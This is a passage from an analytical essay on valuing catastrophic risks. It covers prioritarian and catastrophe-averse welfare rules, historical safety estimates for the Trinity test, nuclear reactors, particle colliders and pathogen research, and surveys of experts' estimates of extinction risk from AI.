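0.18 H(1) + 0.01 H(2) < 0.20 H(1)

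which means that H(2) is less than twice H(1). Someone who is catastrophe averse thinks it is more than twice, and so has to leave all the risk on Anna.

Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent and that harm depends only on the number of deaths. Officials can avoid the contradiction by counting fairness as a separate good, as the model in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) does, but they still have to trade fairness against avoiding catastrophe. In the invented example, waiting ten years makes extinction less likely but leaves most of the danger with the old and the ill. Someone who cares about equal risks therefore has a reason to allow the technology now, when everyone would face the same 1% risk.

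### Two kinds of prioritarianism

When outcomes are uncertain, prioritarians can give extra weight to the worse off at two points. In the ex ante form, they calculate each person's expected welfare, apply the weighting, and add up the results. In the ex post form, they apply the weighting to each person's welfare in each possible outcome, add up the results for each outcome, and then take the expected value. The table scores the three gambles using the square root of welfare, with welfare set at 100 for survival and 0 for death. The last row uses a rule that the economist Marc Fleurbaey prefers to both. Scores are comparable only within a row.

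| Rule | Shared fate | Opposite fates | Boris always dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 14.1 | 14.1 | 10 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The ex ante form of prioritarianism favors fair chances, as Diamond does. Both forms are catastrophe neutral because they treat a shared fate and opposite fates the same. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the best-known economic models of climate change are neutral too, because they add up welfare in the utilitarian way.

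Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism give different answers about a risk that everyone shares. Suppose a technology would raise everyone's welfare from 80 to 100 if it works and reduce it to zero if it fails. An ex ante prioritarian accepts the technology if the chance of failure is below 20%, because each person then gains in expectation. An ex post prioritarian who values welfare by its square root accepts it only below 10.6%, because this weighting makes the loss from 80 to zero count for much more relative to the gain from 80 to 100.

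Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, objects that the ex post form overrules everyone's own judgment here even though no inequality can result. Adler and Chris Sanchirico, who defend an ex post approach, point out that expected welfare doesn't reflect the inequalities that appear once a gamble is over. This is a good reason for an ex post approach in general, but it doesn't apply when everyone wins or loses together. A prioritarian can still answer that she cares how badly off people end up, whether or not everyone else is just as badly off.

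The ex ante form also has a difficulty, because it can treat a change as harmless even when the change is certain to make the distribution of welfare worse. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt those in the tropics, or do the reverse. Everyone may gain or lose, so nobody's expected welfare falls, but either outcome leaves the world more unequal.

Fleurbaey's rule converts each outcome into the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of those levels. If outcomes are compared by adding up the square roots of people's welfare, for example, an outcome in which Anna has 100 and Boris has 0 is as good as one in which both have 25. The rule follows people's own judgment when they all face the same fate, and penalises inequality when they don't. It therefore ranks a shared fate above opposite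 fates, which makes it catastrophe accepting.

The rule with square roots favours a 1% chance that all eight billion people die over the certain death of 80 million, and it would still favour the gamble if the chance of extinction were almost 2%. Fleurbaey suspects that people want to avoid disasters that affect everyone, no matter what, only because they worry about later generations, whom a full analysis would include in the population. That may well explain the intuition. But his framework assumes a fixed population, so it can't include people whose existence depends on whether the disaster happens.

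The rule also has the practical drawback that its ranking can depend on people the decision doesn't affect. Suppose Boris is sure of a welfare of 2, and Anna can have either 2 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 0. The gamble doesn't affect Boris and is neutral for Anna, but Fleurbaey's rule ranks it below the certain 2 because she will end up either above or below him. The dead are also unaffected by our decisions, so the rule can make today's policy depend on how well they lived, much like the ceiling on value that Wilkinson criticised. The obvious repair is to judge any group that runs a risk together by its own expected welfare, whatever level everyone else is sure of, but Fleurbaey shows that this leads back to adding up expected welfare. A later paper, *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013), finds that a rule of Fleurbaey's type that ignores the dead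 must either be utilitarian or multiply people's welfare in a particular way.

### Catastrophe aversion and discounting

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, use a multiplicative rule that can express catastrophe aversion. For people with welfare u₁, u₂ and so on, the value of an outcome is

[1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)…] / ε

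where a positive ε means aversion to catastrophe. If ε is 0.5 and a survivor has a welfare of 1, the outcome is worth 1.5 if both Anna and Boris live, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. A shared fate is then worth 0.75 on average and opposite fates are worth 1.

This aversion conflicts with equality, much as in Keeney's result. With the same ε, the rule assigns a value of 1.625 to an outcome in which Anna has 1.5 and Boris has 0.5, but only 1.5 to one in which they have 1 each.

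The rule also leads a planner to discount the welfare of later generations, even though the rule itself treats all generations alike. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next generation never lives, and that each generation that lives has a welfare of 1. A small gain for the present generation counts in full if there is no next generation and by half if there is, so each unit is worth 0.55 on average. The same gain for the next generation counts by half, and only if that generation lives, so each unit is worth 0.45. The next generation therefore gets 82% of the present one's weight, whereas the chance that it never lives would by itself reduce its weight only to 90%. A planner who fears catastrophe wants the present to go well partly because no later generation may live. Longtermists might have expected such a planner to give later generations more weight.

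The choice of rule can matter a lot in practice. Méjean's *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* reports that the planner's attitude to risk greatly affects how much to spend on limiting climate change in a model by Bommier and colleagues, where the catastrophe can represent human extinction.

### The invented example with an exponent

A simple way to express catastrophe aversion is to set the harm of an event that kills d people equal to d to the power a. If a is 1, harm is proportional to deaths. If a is above 1, a single disaster is worse than several smaller ones that kill the same number of people in total.

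Without the technology, 10 million people a year die of causes it would have prevented. Take one such year as the unit, so that its harm is 1. Extinction kills 800 times as many people, so its harm is 800^a. Allowing the technology now carries an expected harm of 0.01 × 800^a. Waiting carries 0.005 × 800^a, plus 10 for the ten years of delay. The two are equal when

0.005 × 800^a = 10, or 800^a = 2,000

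which gives a = log 2,000 / log 800, or about 1.14.

| Exponent a | Harm of allowing now | Harm of waiting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 1.14 | 20.4 | 20.2 |
| 1.2 | 30.5 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 6,400 | 3,210 |

The exact crossing point deserves limited weight because it depends on treating each year's deaths as one event. Disease mostly kills people one at a time, and if each of those deaths counts as a separate event, waiting is better above about 1.04. If all ten years' deaths count as one event, waiting is better above 1.21. Evans and Verlander found the same kind of problem with limit lines. The calculation also leaves out future generations, the number of years each person loses, and uncertainty about the probabilities.

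In all three versions, however, waiting becomes better once a death in an extinction counts at least 2.5 times as much as an ordinary one, because the delay loses 2.5 lives for each one it is expected to save. This multiplier is easier to argue about than an exponent. If it is above 22.5, even banning the technology for a century does less harm than allowing it after ten years.

Posner's money value for extinction implies a multiplier of this kind. He valued each life at $28 million, a figure he deliberately inflated to reflect the horror of the event, and got $336 quadrillion for a future population of 12 billion. Rheinberger and Treich report that the EPA's figure a decade later was about $8 million per life. The ratio is roughly 3.5, which is enough to favour waiting, but it depends on Posner's guess at how horrified people should be.

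Any multiplier above 1 also conflicts with the Pareto principle in some cases. If everyone were equally likely to die for lack of the technology, each person's risk would be about 1.75% with the delay and 1% without it. A government with a multiplier of 3 would still choose the delay, making everyone alive more likely to die. It could defend the delay on grounds other than the interests of people now alive, such as the survival of humanity, but it couldn't claim that the delay made those people safer.

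### What people say they prefer

Regulators have long assumed that the public is catastrophe averse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. Most surveys since then have found the opposite. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

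Some surveys ask people to choose between a number of deaths that are certain to happen and a gamble. Baruch Fischhoff varied the numbers from 100 to 100,000 deaths, and at least 70% of respondents chose the gamble each time. Other surveys ask which accidents to prevent. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% wanted to concentrate on large accidents. A Swedish study of road safety found a similar preference among the public, but about 40% of public administrators took each side.

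The wording of a question can reverse people's answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked respondents to choose between two programmes. When 400 people would die under one programme, and the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would, 78% chose the gamble. When the same programmes were described by the number of people saved, 72% chose the certain result. James Druckman later gave both the number saved and the number who would die in one question, and 43% chose the certain result. A researcher could therefore produce evidence of catastrophe aversion, or of its opposite, by changing the wording.

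Some questions also test views on fairness more than fear of disaster. Hammerton and colleagues, in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), asked whether it was better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain, or for each of the 100 to face an independent 1% risk of death. Of 118 respondents, 100 chose the certain death, which avoids the 26% chance of two or more deaths under the independent risks. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

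Keller and Sarin also described 100 islanders and a limited supply of serum. If everyone gets the same dose, each islander has a 10% chance of dying. If only the 50 northerners get it, each northerner has a 5% chance and each southerner 15%. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses. Strictly, that choice is catastrophe acceptance, since equal doses make the death toll more variable. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 deaths to 3, and hardly anyone could have been responding to that difference. Respondents' answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so the result is good evidence that they want equal risks but very little evidence of how they view catastrophes.

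The clearest exceptions involve nuclear power and officials. A survey on electricity generation found catastrophe aversion when respondents considered nuclear accidents that might kill thousands. A study of 22 senior French administrators responsible for local safety found it too, though they may have been thinking of their jobs. Rheinberger, however, estimated an exponent of 0.84 from choices about road accidents, which means respondents minded one large accident less than the same number of deaths in small ones. Some said they would hold officials responsible for a series of small accidents but saw a large one as bad luck. If that is the reason, the respondents may have been judging whom to blame more than how bad the deaths are.

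These surveys are reasonable evidence against a regulator's claim that the public wants extra protection from large accidents. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because the choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 lives, and ordinary accidents leave the rest of society intact. One survey in the review, by Sunstein, went up to 200 million deaths and still found acceptance, but he suspects that people neglect very unlikely harms. Psychologists have found that people respond less to each additional death as the numbers grow, which looks more like a limit of imagination than a considered view about the value of life. If Rheinberger's exponent held at every scale, the death of all eight billion people would be only about as bad as 210 million separate deaths.

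## How earlier estimates of technological catastrophe were made and how they fared

Whichever way a government adds up deaths, it has to multiply them by a probability unless it follows the strictest kind of precaution. Scientists have tried to estimate such probabilities for the first atomic bomb, nuclear power stations, particle colliders and pathogen research. Humanity survived all four, but this is weak evidence that the estimates were right, because people usually survive a 1% risk too. We can learn more from how the estimates were made and whether later evidence supported them.

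### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to cause more fusion, the whole atmosphere might burn. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that when the first atomic bomb was tested at Trinity in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

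The fullest surviving calculation is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the test, although Bethe remembered the question as settled beforehand. A fire in the air can spread only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it, and hot air loses energy quickly because X-rays escape. Konopinski and his colleagues compared the two rates at each temperature. When they didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that every reaction releases as much energy as the most energetic one.

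"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) calculated that burning air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at the temperature where the margin was smallest. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The report gave no probability of disaster, but it mentioned a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work.

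Physicists at Oak Ridge did some of that work in the early 1950s, using an accelerator built for the purpose. One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that nobody told him directly why the data mattered. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) later reported a new calculation from the Livermore weapons laboratory that assumed exaggerated reaction rates and a 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times the largest ever set off. In the calculation, the reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. He also pointed out that stars contain nitrogen at high temperatures and show no sign of unusually fast burning. This evidence is very strong, but most of it came after the decision and from laboratories that designed the weapons.

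The number people remember from this episode is Compton's limit on acceptable risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* both give the limit as three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

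Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and he told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. When Kent asked about the three-in-a-million figure in 2000, Bethe suggested through a colleague that Compton had made it up. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton never corrected a published claim that he had gambled with humanity's future. Compton could have both made up the figure and said it. It could not have come from the analysis in LA-602, which contains nothing from which to calculate a probability.

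As a limit on acceptable risk, the figure is less reckless than it sounds if only people alive at the time are counted. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so the limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. But Compton said he would run any risk at all only because of the danger of a Nazi victory, and Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test.

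Other calculations by the same weapons programme went badly wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. The designers needed to predict the yield correctly, whereas LA-602 only had to show that energy losses exceeded energy gains, so many of its errors could be large without changing the conclusion. But exaggerating the known reactions gives no protection if the analysts leave one out, as the Bravo designers did.

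### How often a reactor melts down

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how often an American nuclear power reactor would have a serious accident. Commercial reactors had not operated long enough to base the estimate on past meltdowns, so the team divided possible accidents into smaller failures for which some data existed.

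An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works. A fault tree runs the other way, from the failure of a safeguard back to its possible causes. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start one time in 100. Both draw water through the same valve, which someone has left shut one time in 1,000. The fault tree for emergency cooling then gives a chance of failure of about

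0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011

In the event tree, the core melts if the cooling fails, and the building around it then contains the radiation nine times out of ten. The three possible endings are no meltdown, a contained meltdown, and a meltdown that releases radiation.

| After the pipe breaks | Chance | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 99.89% | Once in 1,000 years |
| Core melts, building holds | 0.099% | Once in 1 million years |
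| Core melts, building fails | 0.011% | Once in 9 million years |

An analyst who forgot the valve would expect a meltdown only once in 10 million years, eleven times too rarely.

Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and thought most meltdowns would kill few people. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites, and put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

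After critics objected, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but was certain that the error bounds were too narrow. The data were often poor, and failures with a common cause were hard to model. The reviewers still valued event trees and fault trees and wanted regulators to use them more. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

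Power reactors have now run long enough for a rough check of the study's estimate. Those in the United States have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, over which the study's rate implies an average of 0.25 meltdowns. One has occurred, which is unsurprising because the rate implies a 22% chance of at least one. Worldwide, power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, over which the same rate implies an average of one meltdown, but five reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

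Five meltdowns is at the edge of the study's range, if the factor of five applies to meltdowns. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Rasmussen's team studied two American plants and Chernobyl was a very different design. One tsunami also caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima by knocking out the power for cooling. Counting them as a single accident leaves three where the study predicts one. So the estimate was probably too optimistic, but by a small factor for such a rare event, and Lewis was right about the error bounds. The study's figures for accidents that kill thousands of people soon after the release remain untested, because no such accident has happened.

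### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collider might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert any nuclei it touched, and eventually the whole planet, into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger, and a group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, did its own analysis.

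Both groups had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist or couldn't form at RHIC. They also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have been causing violent collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The CERN group used a similar argument based on how rarely stars explode. Both groups used this evidence to calculate upper bounds on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. Kent multiplied the bounds by the six billion people then alive.

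| Analysis | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The physicists' comments on these numbers were worse than the numbers. In their first version, the Brookhaven reviewers called a bound of 1 in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, although its own bound allowed for about one destroyed Earth in that time. After Kent complained, the Brookhaven reviewers withdrew their reassurances and declined to say what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had authorised the experiment partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to obtain authorisation again.

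Kent acknowledged that a bound is not an estimate, and that the risk is zero if accepted physics is correct. His main complaint was that nobody had agreed on an acceptable risk before physicists chosen by the laboratories calculated a bound and declared it low enough. He thought it clear that RHIC would never have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

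For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, under which an event that might kill about five people should happen less than once in a million years. Scaling that limit up to everyone alive gives a yearly limit on extinction of about 1 in 10¹⁵, and counting future generations lowers it to 1 in 10²². *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts Posner's complaint that the Brookhaven reviewers wanted the experiment to go ahead, and his proposal for a federal board with the power to forbid such projects.

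Kent is right that someone should have set the limit first, preferably someone other than the laboratories. His numbers are less convincing, because they leave out the benefits of the research, as he partly concedes, and because no review could show that a risk is as low as 1 in 10¹⁵.

The argument from nature also had a gap that the reviewers missed. If such collisions did destroy planets, anyone able to ask about the risk would still be on a planet that had survived by chance, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. They corrected for this bias with a model of when planets form and found a risk below 1 in 10¹² a year.

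Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's 2008 review of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was better constructed, and CERN went ahead with the collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped those made by cosmic rays, and they would have done their damage long ago. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would take longer to consume the Earth than it will last, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

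### The chance that the argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk, and objects that the chance of an error in the estimate is far larger than that. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) expresses the same objection as a formula.

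Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the chance of X is the chance that both X and A are true plus the chance that X is true and A is false. Each of these is the chance of A being true or false, multiplied by the chance of X in that case:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument is wrong one time in 1,000, and the risk in that case is one in 1,000. Then

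P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the reported risk had been 10%, the same possibility of error would have made almost no difference. The next table starts from a reported risk of one in a billion and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Overall risk |
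|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million |

There is some evidence about how often arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a life may depend on it. The CERN group's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps, so even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing. An error can lie in the calculations, in the model of the particular case, as in the Bravo test, or in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin made the last kind of error when he estimated the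 Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat.

The best way to reduce the chance of error is to find another argument that doesn't rely on the first. Two independent arguments that each fail one time in 1,000 will both fail only one time in a million (the last row of the table). The LHC review was stronger than a single calculation because it used more than one argument, but its arguments all rely on present-day physics, so they are not fully independent.

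The risk if the argument is wrong is much harder to estimate. For illustration, Ord and colleagues treated 1,000 expected deaths as acceptable for the LHC and assumed that its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance of disaster if the argument was wrong would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to assume that it was. But a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw, and their corrected bound on the risk was lower than the CERN group's. The formula therefore gives good reason to distrust a figure of one in a billion, but replacing that figure requires guessing the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong.

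Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might also be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that the report's figure should be taken at face value, the overall risk is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times that figure.

### Rival estimates for pathogen research

In October 2014 the American government paused funding for some research that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. Two estimates of the risk appeared soon afterwards. For one, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby took the recorded rate of infections in American high-security laboratories, about one per 500 laboratory-years, and multiplied it by a 5% to 60% chance that an infection would spread widely. They estimated that a year's work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic.

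Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam whose experiments had helped start the controversy, replied that these records didn't describe a laboratory like his. He multiplied the risk by further reduction factors for his laboratory's safeguards and concluded that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier had a fair point that safeguards vary, and his were unusually strict. But his figure is small because he multiplied many small numbers together, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that his argument is wrong, and the lower of the other estimates is correct in that case, the risk would be at least one in a million a year, over 30,000 times his figure.

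The government commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits, and the firm finished its report in 2016. Gryphon's analysts used fault trees and simulated outbreaks, but found too little information about human error in laboratories to predict reliably how often accidents would happen. So they mainly estimated *relative* risk, meaning how much worse an accident with a modified virus would be than the same accident with a natural one. If both viruses escape equally often, the unknown accident rate cancels out of the comparison.

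This was a sensible way around the missing data, and it helped identify which experiments needed the closest attention. But it could not show whether the total risk was acceptable, because doubling a risk may be fine if it was negligible to begin with, but not if it was serious. The analysts also described the benefits mostly in words rather than numbers, so nobody could subtract the risks from them.

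The government's advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the work and concluded that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and required a panel to review the most worrying proposals before they received funding. The dispute about the probabilities was never settled. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous research of this kind while officials wrote a new policy.

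### What made some estimates useful

The Reactor Safety Study's most useful result was its ranking of dangers. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of the largest pipes, which had worried regulators most. An engineer could have used that ranking even if every frequency in the study was ten times too low. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. After the accident, regulators applied the study's method to individual plants, and it helped them judge proposals against their safety goals.

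Minor reactor failures can reveal that a risk estimate is wrong before a disaster does. In 1982, researchers at Oak Ridge used records of near misses at American reactors in the 1970s to estimate the rate of severe core damage. Their estimate was more than ten times that of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Some of those near misses led to repairs, so the rate for later years should be lower. Laboratory accidents could provide similar evidence for pathogen research if laboratories reported them fully. Colliders offer no comparable evidence, because the feared accident would destroy the whole Earth and has no minor version. For AI, people disagree about which incidents count as near misses.

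LA-602 was useful for a different reason. It reduced the question to a few quantities, the most important of which was how readily nitrogen fuses, which physicists could measure with an accelerator. Someone who distrusted Teller and Konopinski could check that number without relying on the rest of their work. Nobody can check Compton's estimate of three in a million this way, because nobody knows how he calculated it.

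Checking works best when the checkers want to find a mistake. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team estimate the risk, another try to demonstrate a danger, and the two criticise each other in turn. At Brookhaven, outsiders took on the second role without being asked, but some of their criticism came too late. Kent's proposal to agree first on a limit on acceptable risk would also have helped, because with almost any written limit the reviewers could hardly have described a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth as comfortable.

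## How far estimates of AI catastrophe can be trusted

Physicists could check the argument that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere by measuring how readily nitrogen fuses, but no single measurement would settle whether advanced AI will kill everyone. Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are judgments collected from researchers or forecasters. A few come from models that represent a disaster as a series of steps, each with its own probability.

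A government may not need an exact figure. Suppose that in the invented example ten years of safety work halve the risk, whatever its starting level. If we count only people now alive, the delay causes 100 million deaths and is worthwhile when the starting risk is above 2.5%. The estimates would be good enough if they showed whether the starting risk is above or below 2.5%.

### What AI researchers say

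In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 replied. They asked each respondent one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
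| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median estimate was 5% for AI advances destroying humanity in any way, but 10% for humanity being destroyed through loss of control of AI. The second risk can't be more likely than the first, which includes it. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so it is unlikely that one group was just more pessimistic than the other. People tend to give round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. But anyone using the survey still has to choose between the two figures.

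Answers about timing are even less consistent. The respondents thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2116. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, defends them in its *FAQ* but concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable.

It also acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and mentions some evidence that the share is low. The share matters to a government that cares about deaths, because if only a fifth of the 5% refers to everyone dying, the chance of extinction is 1%, the figure Jones assumed, and the ten-year delay is no longer worthwhile.

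Critics often suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the result. But estimates from people who have hardly considered the subject are also open to doubt, because expertise in building AI doesn't make someone an expert in how it might go wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

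Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking about extinction in this way at all, because the framing may promote the idea. According to AI Impacts, half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before extinction was mentioned. That answers part of the complaint, but the form of a question can greatly affect the answers. In one experiment, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower.

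AI Impacts doubts that this result would hold up elsewhere. It points out that someone whose real guess was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair point about what respondents meant. But if the experiment holds up, many people have no settled probability to report, and the questioner partly creates the number they give.

The median answer to the general question has since doubled to 10%, and the mean is 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest round. The researchers collected these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Only about a tenth of the people they invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The increase is also hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, the average chance respondents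 gave to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, even though they had come to expect powerful AI much sooner.

People who speak publicly about the risk disagree far more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction or something less. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with current and former AI lab staff, one of whom, Geoffrey Irving, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. The interviewers found these people through their own contacts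 and admit that the group is not representative.

Audiences at public events are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk before an event at Harvard was between 40% and 60%. Such figures show that some well-informed people are very worried, but a poll of volunteers can produce almost any average, depending on who takes part.

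### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried to improve on surveys with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events a year or so ahead. The participants exchanged arguments for months before giving their final answers. Grace and colleagues report each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

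| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5% to 10% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' median is eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. In the invented example, this difference determines whether the delay is worthwhile. Halving a 3% risk saves 120 million lives, more than are lost to the delay, while halving a 0.38% risk saves only 15 million. The intervals reflect how much each median might change if the organisers had recruited other people of the same kind, not how far the median might be from the truth.

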